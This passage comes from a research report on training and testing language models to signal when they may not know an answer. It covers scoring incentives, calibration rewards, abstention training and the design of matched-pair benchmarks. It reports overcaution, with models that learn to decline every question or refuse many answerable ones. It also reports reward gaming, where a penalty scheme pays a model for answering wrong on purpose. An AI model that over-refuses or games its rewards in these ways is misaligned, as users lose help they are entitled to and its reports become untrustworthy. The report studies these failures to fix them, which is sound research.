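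The models generally followed each language's habits. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more often, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. But the same participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, probably because a phrase like "I think" is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt, as with the polite "I do not know" of the Classical Chinese model described earlier. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

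Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger of emphatic answers by multiplying the share that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Emphatic answers were relatively rare in Japanese, so these figures don't show that a Japanese speaker would rely on more wrong answers overall.

The models in the study are now old. All five languages have a great deal of text, so the study can't show how people interpret doubt in Tamil or Swahili. Its prompts also made the models express certainty or doubt every time, which chatbots seldom do unprompted. Earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on answers that express neither even more than on emphatic ones.

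## How can models be trained to signal that they may not know?

A model may register internally that a question is unfamiliar, but it will signal this to the user only if it has been trained to. Common training methods tend to discourage such signals.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none. Guessing never scores lower on average than abstaining, so developers who optimise a model for such tests will tend to get one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented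 facts.

They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, is the case t = 0.5.

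The same incentive operates during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, the usual score is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. Its share of right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but its abstentions fell from 6% to zero. After the same training, Qwen 2.5 7B's abstentions fell from 32.5% to zero.

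Reinforcement learning can also make well-calibrated models overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found this effect, including one on training that rewards the responses people prefer. However, Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with rewards only for right answers. Its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 40% to 46% on six unfamiliar sets of questions but fell from 53% to 37% on the kind it had trained on. The error fell there only because the model became more accurate, not because it became more careful. After training, it was right 63% of the time, and all its scores match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer.

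### Training on examples of doubt

An older approach is to train the model on examples of when to express doubt. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They trained it on all the questions with their correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

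The R-Tuning paper tested three small models, now long out of date, on two collections of questions. On subjects from the training set, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary training did in all six comparisons. On other subjects it did better in four of the six, and on one collection LLaMA 7B's ranking score was 74.6, down from 78.1 with ordinary training. Training models to express doubt on some subjects therefore helped on others, but not reliably.

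Later researchers have used a version of R-Tuning that teaches the model to reply "I don't know" instead. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It declined 87.8% of them, although the same model had answered 81.7% correctly before the training. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also adapted R-Tuning to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but their model declined only 2.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different training set-ups, but it suggests that how often a model declines unfamiliar questions can depend more on the details of its training than on what it knows.

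### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state its confidence and includes that figure in the reward:

reward = r − (q − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model that states 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

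If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating exactly p as its confidence. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties for miscalibration can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model would earn −0.19 on average if it gave an answer with an even chance of being right and stated 50% confidence. It would earn 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer and stated 0% confidence.

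Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table compares the trained model with the original and with one rewarded only for right answers.

| Model | Trained questions: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar questions: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
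|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration error was still 21% on the unfamiliar questions, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. However, it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones about as reliably on these questions as on the kind it was trained on.

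Accuracy can suffer in practice, even though the theory predicts no conflict. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train two small Qwen3 models on mathematics. The larger model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American competition, peaked around step 400 and then declined while its confidence scores kept improving. The smaller model ended up stating only 0%, 10% or 20% confidence.

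### When a model learns to decline everything

When a model states its confidence, someone else must still decide when that confidence is too low. Developers can instead reward abstention directly, giving 1 point for a right answer, c points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c. This is the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = c, on a different scale.

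In practice, this simple reward can produce a model that never answers. When Arora and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with c = 0.4, it learned to abstain on every training problem. Gao and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Early in training, many groups of attempts contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. The abstentions score best in those groups, so training makes abstaining more likely in general. Once the model abstains on nearly every attempt, it no longer produces right answers for training to reinforce, so it stops improving.

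KARL tries to avoid this by estimating during training which questions the model can currently answer. If at least one of the model's attempts at a question is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no attempt is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first stage, half the training questions use the ordinary reward, which is given only for right answers and so doesn't encourage abstention when every attempt fails. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all questions.

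The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B responded after different kinds of training on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, declined to answer and answered incorrectly, in that order. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told it may abstain | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
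| Right answers only | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 |
| Simple reward for abstaining | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

Compared with the untrained model, KARL reduced wrong answers while raising accuracy, the result Gao and colleagues emphasise. But when the same model was trained only for right answers, it got 13.6 more questions right per 100 on Natural Questions than with KARL, and 27 more wrong. KARL is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. On BioASQ, training only for right answers produced 8.3 more right answers per 100 and 24.5 more wrong ones, which lowers that threshold to about a third.

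REIN also uses repeated attempts, 16 for each training question. The model writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on whether its draft conclusion is reliable, and finally an answer or "I don't know". It earns a reward for a correct verdict and for abstaining on a question that none of the 16 attempts got right.

The reinforcement learning used only school-level mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues then tested two models on those problems, harder mathematics and two sets of common-sense and science questions. On average, REIN got 71.7% right, 18.8% wrong and declined the rest. The standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models answered everything, getting 70.8% right and 29.2% wrong. REIN thus gave about a third fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones overall. On the harder mathematics, the share of problems that Qwen declined rose from 3.2% at the easiest level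 to 31.8% at the hardest.

To check whether Qwen's abstentions were justified, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and considered an abstention justified only if all 64 were wrong. By this standard, 17% to 22% of its abstentions were unjustified, depending on the test. It also answered 27% to 34% of the questions it should have declined.

A single success in many attempts is weak evidence that a model can answer a question reliably, however. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will be right. If any attempt is right, the abstention part of REIN's reward gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. But a tenant deciding whether to withhold rent would want the model to decline a question that it gets wrong 19 times out of 20. KARL and REIN mainly teach models to recognise questions that they almost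 never get right, rather than to decline whenever an answer is unreliable.

### Failing gracefully

Arora and colleagues keep the preference for right answers over abstentions and for abstentions over errors, but change what training maximises. For each question, their method increases

(1 − c) × ln(chance of a right answer) + c × ln(1 − chance of a wrong answer).

The logarithm keeps the model from settling on abstention. Suppose c = 0.4 and the model abstains 99% of the time and is right the other 1%. Doubling its chance of a right answer to 2% would increase the simple average reward by only 0.006, but it increases this formula's value by 0.42, so training keeps pushing the model to answer.

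A drawback of the formula is that it can encourage the model to answer some questions it should always decline. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success and c is 0.8, the simple reward is highest when the model never answers, while the new formula's reward is highest when the model answers a quarter of the time.

A single model can learn several levels of caution. During training, the researchers added a sentence to each problem, from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer" for c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8. On AIME problems, the most cautious instruction reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The problems were so hard for this model that it had to decline at least 73% of them to achieve this.

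The researchers then tested the mathematics-trained model on 8,220 AbstentionBench questions about subjects such as history, medicine and geography. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. The model's F1 rose from 0.472 with the second most optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

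This is encouraging but modest evidence of transfer. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score about 0.62 if all the questions were pooled. The test also has no category for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. It counts declining these as a mistake, even though declining is the right response when someone asks about a law or disease that the training text barely covered.

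### Learning to seek a missing fact

When a tenant leaves out the length of a fixed term, it helps more for the chatbot to ask for it than to refuse to answer. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to choose between answering and seeking more information. They removed different pieces of information from medical cases and from questions that require several facts, had the model answer each resulting version ten times, and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained the model to predict this share before answering, with the probability it gave to "answer now" rather than "seek more information" serving as the prediction.

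One case was a newborn with a bowel obstruction. From the medical history alone, Qwen3.5 9B named the right disease in 20% of attempts, and adding an X-ray raised this to 40%. Before training, the model's confidence was 96% without the X-ray and 99% with it. After training, it was about 50% in both situations and rose to 97% only when the record also included the biopsy that settled the diagnosis. The trained model was still too confident without the biopsy, but it had learned to distinguish decisive evidence from evidence that was only relevant.

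Varying the information missing from the training cases was important. Qwen3.5 9B models trained only on complete cases learned which problems were hard, but their confidence followed changes in the evidence less well. This suggests that well-written exam questions, which contain everything needed for an answer, are poor training for conversations where users leave out details.

Predicting whether a model will be right may not require privileged access to that model's knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B to predict how often another model, Kimi K2.6, would be right. By the study's main measure of error, its predictions were at least as accurate as Kimi's own trained predictions on all three sets of questions. A developer could therefore use one model to decide when another should seek more information, although a 4-billion-parameter model made much worse predictions.

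With this method, a model recognises that something is missing but doesn't ask for it. Li and colleagues cite two 2026 projects that come closer to a conversation. LA-CDM trains a model to diagnose a patient over several turns, using its stated confidence in its current hypothesis to decide whether to request another test. Abstain-R1 trains models to abstain when they lack enough information, then follow the refusal with a clarification.

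### When nobody has checked the answers

All these methods learn from questions with known answers, as did the small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on internal activations. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of R-Tuning that identified doubtful questions without an answer key. They put each question to the model ten times and labelled the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". The variant generally ranked answers better than the original, but it still trained the model on the correct answers. It would also tend to label a question "sure" if the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

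Only someone who knows Danish law can check answers about Danish tenancy law. Subjects with little text probably also have few ready-made question sets, so the material for training models to signal doubt is likely to be scarcest where users most need a warning. Developers will often have to train on well-documented subjects and hope that the result carries over to others.

A model's ranking of its answers by confidence seems to carry over to unfamiliar questions better than its overall level of confidence. RLCR's AUROC hardly changed between trained and unfamiliar questions, but its calibration error rose from 3% to 21%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern between two sets of medical cases. Qwen3.5 9B was right 81% of the time on the first set, where it chose among four abdominal diseases, and 50% of the time on the second, where it had to name the diagnosis itself. After training on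 the easier set, it was still too confident on the harder one, though less so than before training. After training on the harder set, it was too cautious on the easier one and worse calibrated there than before training. Training on either set improved its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on the other.

Training on well-documented questions, which a model usually gets right, could therefore leave it too confident about thinly covered ones. If its confidence is still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a small set of checked local answers might be enough to correct the overall level, just as about 200 labelled examples were nearly enough to reset the threshold for Tamil. But when Wu and Xiao gave familiar words new meanings, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. None of the training studies tested whether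 their methods help with such cases, or with questions where the model applies another country's rule.

Training also has to reward a model for saying which situations its answer covers, and none of these methods specifically does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out context the user hasn't stated. For example, someone might ask about "phones", meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobiles. A tenant's unstated country is the same kind of context. A program that compares responses with a single Danish reference answer would mark the Californian rule wrong, whether or not the model had said it was Californian.

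A developer could instead check each answer against the law of the place it names and give no credit to answers that name no place. The training questions could then come from places whose law is well documented, because a model can learn to begin with "In California" without checked answers about Denmark. These studies don't show whether the habit of naming the place would carry over to places absent from the training questions.

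## How should a test of this ability be designed?

A developer who trains a model to flag the limits of its knowledge needs to test it on ordinary cases as well as unusual ones like the Danish tenant's. The test should record whether the model flags the unusual cases, because counting wrong answers about Danish law measures only the gaps in its knowledge. The ordinary cases are needed to check whether the model flags questions selectively. A chatbot that attaches the same disclaimer to every legal answer would warn every Danish tenant, and an overcautious one would decline many Danish questions along with many Californian ones.

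### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two prompts that contain the same question about different settings, one that training text covers well and one that it covers thinly. For example, a tenant in California and a tenant in Denmark might each describe the same missed rent payment and ask how many days they have to pay. The wording, the length and the kind of answer required stay the same.

The language should stay the same too, even though most Danes would write in Danish. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions from 86 countries and translated them into English. On subjects such as mathematics, where the answer is the same everywhere, Llama 3.1 8B got 53.8% of the questions right in English but 37.5% in their original languages. A test that switched from English to Danish would mix the effect of the language with the effect of not knowing Danish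 law.

Danish questions might also be harder for reasons unrelated to coverage. To check, a researcher can supply the relevant statute with each question. If the model then does equally well in both settings, the gap without the statute probably comes from what it has learned. The researcher can also add pairs in which the place doesn't affect the answer, such as counting the days between two dates. If confidence falls on the Danish version of these, the model is reacting to the word "Denmark" rather than to a gap in its knowledge. Romanou and colleagues use a similar control when they compare languages. They take the drop in accuracy on regional questions and subtract the drop on questions with the same answer everywhere.

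The model should answer each question twice, once with no option to abstain and once under ordinary conditions. The forced answer shows whether the model would have been right, and therefore whether the user needed a warning.

### Why average confidence is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 matched pairs, getting 88% right with an average confidence of 86% in the well-covered setting, and 58% right with an average confidence of 80% in the thinly covered one. Accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 6, so the drop in confidence was a fifth of the drop in accuracy. (On the questions translated into 13 languages, it was about half.) If confidence also fell by 6 points on the pairs where the place makes no difference, the whole drop in confidence may be a reaction to the country's name.

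Two different models could produce these averages. One might state 80% confidence in every answer about the unusual setting, so its confidence couldn't separate the 58 right answers from the 42 wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Another might state 95% for each right answer and about 59% for each wrong one, which also averages 80% but separates them perfectly (AUROC 1). A system that accepted only the second model's answers above 90% would make no mistakes. Yet the second model's expected calibration error would be 28 points, compared with 22 for the first. As *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains, that measure mixes the overall level of confidence with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

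The test has to check whether confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones within the unusual group, because pooling the two groups can hide a failure. A model that stated 86% confidence for every ordinary question and 80% for every unusual one would have a pooled AUROC of 0.69, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within either group.

Warnings expressed in words should be assessed in the same way. The table shows how often three invented chatbots, all with the accuracy given above, attach a warning to their answers.

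| When the chatbot warns | Ordinary, right (of 88) | Ordinary, wrong (of 12) | Unusual, right (of 58) | Unusual, wrong (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 88 | 12 | 58 | 42 |
| Whenever the question mentions Denmark | 0 | 0 | 58 | 42 |
| When the answer seems doubtful | 4 | 6 | 15 | 30 |

A test that counted only errors caught in the unusual group and needless warnings in the ordinary group would give a perfect score to the chatbot that reacts to "Denmark". But a Danish tenant learns from its warning only that answers about Denmark are less reliable in general, whereas when the third chatbot gives a warning, its answer is wrong two times out of three.

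The test also needs a rule for what counts as a warning. Under Ceron and colleagues' WildSEEK criterion, an answer based on American rules passes if it prominently says so or tells the user to check local rules. A stock disclaimer could meet the second condition. A stricter rule would require the warning to identify what is uncertain, such as the Danish deadline. Wang and Suresh want future evaluations to examine the separate question of whether readers act on such a warning.

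### Where the questions could come from

With an open training corpus, researchers can choose test settings by how much of the training text covers them. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. Wikipedia page views, a common substitute for such counts, correlated strongly with them overall (average rank correlation 0.76) but barely among the rarest half (0.10). Correlations tend to be weaker within a narrower range, and the correlation for the most common half was also lower (0.41). Still, page views seem a poor way to tell which of two obscure subjects has less coverage.

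Such counts aren't available for the leading chatbots, and a count of zero may only mean that the index was offline, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* points out.

Researchers who can train a model can choose what its training data covers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used pairs of documents absent from OLMo 2's training data, adding one of each pair to its training and holding back the other. After a single exposure, the model's predictions improved more on the added document in 85% of 4,832 pairs. If researchers choose which document to add at random, neither group should be harder on average. But better predictions on a document don't mean that the model can answer questions about it.

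An invented institution is certain to be absent from a model's training data, and the researcher can write the answer key without a local expert. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds parallel versions of the same texts and tasks, one with real names and one with invented names, while controlling their difficulty. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the names in a question and its supporting passages with invented ones, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on memory instead of the passages. Both methods are useful for testing how a model handles a document such as a university's regulations. They don't reproduce thin coverage, where a model has learned a little about a subject and may answer as if that were enough. An unfamiliar name can also make a model more cautious. In PHANTOMBENCH, abstention on invented terms tracked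 abstention on rare real terms, but the real terms also had unusual names.

Real questions checked by local people come closest to a user's case. INCLUDE-2.0 has more than 220,000 such questions in 91 languages, with native speakers checking their quality. In the original languages, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 86.1% of questions on widely documented facts about a place and 72.5% of questions on facts that appear mainly in local sources. However, the questions in the two groups aren't matched pairs, and INCLUDE-2.0 didn't measure confidence. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into these groups itself, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

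Test designers should not fill the unusual group with questions that models fail, because doing so guarantees lower accuracy on that group. Romanou and colleagues found that on 13.6% of regional questions, 23 models together did no better than chance in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. The models may well have lacked the knowledge to answer, but a question with a wrong answer key would also end up in this set.

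Several tests from 2026 already hold the question fixed and change the place. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a place. The questions had answers for 49 combinations of country and language. In languages other than English, half of the responses included the American answer, compared with 26% expected from coincidence. Most of the excess came from models that listed the American answer alongside local ones or preferred it among several valid answers. The researchers then named the place. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors. *MAPLE* (2026) includes news questions that deliberately omit the country, and annotators check that the right answer differs between two countries.

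*CrossLex* applies the idea to law. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time. When it had to match conclusions to China, California and Germany for the same facts, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can evidently recognise a correct rule and still assign it to the wrong jurisdiction. CrossLex doesn't measure confidence, and all three jurisdictions have plenty of published law. Adding a small country and a confidence score would bring it close to the matched-pair design.

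### Know2Guess

Unanswerable questions are easier to produce than local ones because the right response is always to abstain. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 240 of them with 960 answerable questions in four zones. Zones A and B contain questions from public collections, with better-known subjects in A. Zone C contains altered versions of such questions, for example with a plausible wrong answer suggested first. Zone D contains the unanswerable questions. Of these, 96 concern invented people, works or records, 84 combine plausible elements into an undocumented claim, and 60 omit the fact needed to answer, such as which of two identical folders somebody moved.

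Nine open models with up to 24 billion parameters answered 1,080 of the questions. Each model's reliability score is the percentage of questions that it either answered correctly in zones A to C or abstained from answering in zone D.

| Model | Reliability | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 57.0 | 48.3 | 5.7 | 92.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 54.0 | 44.2 | 3.6 | 93.9 |
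| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.5 | 41.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 |

A test with only unanswerable questions would have given Qwen3 8B a perfect score, but the model also declined more than a third of answerable questions. A program that declined everything would score 19.7% for reliability, higher than three of the nine models. Shortening the instructions raised the share of unanswerable questions that Llama 3 8B declined from 11% to 73%, while lowering its accuracy on answerable ones by about four points.

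Public questions may have appeared in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Meng and colleagues labelled each public question as low, medium or high risk, using clues such as how well known its subject is, and compared accuracy between the groups. The results were inconclusive. Strict matching by zone, subject and question type left only ten questions in each group, and looser matching gave conflicting results. Qwen3.5 9B scored 9 points higher on high-risk questions when they were matched by subject alone, but 10 points lower when they were matched by zone alone.

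A more serious weakness of Zone D is that its unanswerable questions can largely be identified by their wording. A simple program that looked only at words and short strings of letters separated them from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" were typical of the unanswerable questions. A model could therefore decline because of a question's wording, regardless of what it knows about the subject. Meng and colleagues report this problem and warn against treating a high score as proof of self-knowledge.

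Like AbstentionBench, Know2Guess gives a model no credit for declining an answerable question that it would otherwise get wrong. Qwen3.5 9B gave wrong answers to 399 of the 867 answerable questions. If it had declined those 399 instead, its reliability would have stayed the same and the test would have recorded 399 unnecessary abstentions. The matched-pair design avoids this by treating a warning as needless only if the model gets the question right when forced to answer.

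### Who marks the answers?

The less text there is about a place, the harder it is to find somebody who can write and check an answer key. Mor-Lan and colleagues employed 16 bilingual annotators for their 44 questions and had a second person check each answer. In CrossLex, two legally trained reviewers examined only the questions for which three models gave the same answer and cited suitable authorities. That filter removes many of the questions that models get wrong, and it would probably remove the most for a country whose law was barely covered in the models' training. A model that drafts the key can also get it wrong, as happened in the study of redefined words.

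Marking the answers is no easier. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that a program looking for an exact match with the key rejected 48 of 115 right answers. When they used these marks to choose a method for adjusting the models' confidence, the results were worse. With a threshold of 80%, the chosen methods accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance. In a matched-pair test, a key that is too strict for the unusual setting would exaggerate the loss of accuracy. If the 58% in the invented example should have been 68%, confidence reflected 30% of the loss instead of 20%.

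A model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer worded differently from the answer key, but it may rely on its own knowledge instead of the key. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the answers in a key with plausible wrong ones and told judges to mark by the new key. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell from 99.4% to 98.1%. A judge that has learned the Californian notice period could mark a correct Danish one as a mistake. Judges may also favour their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether judges can abstain when they lack enough basis for a judgment.

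Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting an LLM judge's results with a smaller set of human marks. In its simplest form, the correction adds the average difference between the human's marks and the judge's to the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge marks 58% of 400 answers on Danish law as right. A Danish lawyer marks 50 of them and finds 34 right, while the judge found 30 of the same 50 right. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the corrected score is 66%. The lawyer's sample has to come from the answers on Danish law, because the judge's errors on Californian law may be different. High agreement with people doesn't remove the need for a correction. In Arawjo's simulations with several common measures of agreement, false findings were most likely when agreement was almost perfect.

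### How many cases are enough?

Rare groups provide few test cases, and Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15. An accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way with 15 cases and about 10 with 100. The ranking is also hard to measure. In the invented example, an AUROC of 0.70 would be uncertain by about 0.10 in the unusual group and 0.14 in the ordinary group, which has only 12 wrong answers to compare.

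Matched pairs reduce this uncertainty because comparing two versions of one question cancels some of the variation between questions. Adding more variations of the same question helps less than the larger number of items suggests. CrossLex's 385 sets of facts consist of seven variations on each of 55 legal issues, and a model that has learned the rule for one issue wrongly may fail all seven of its variations.
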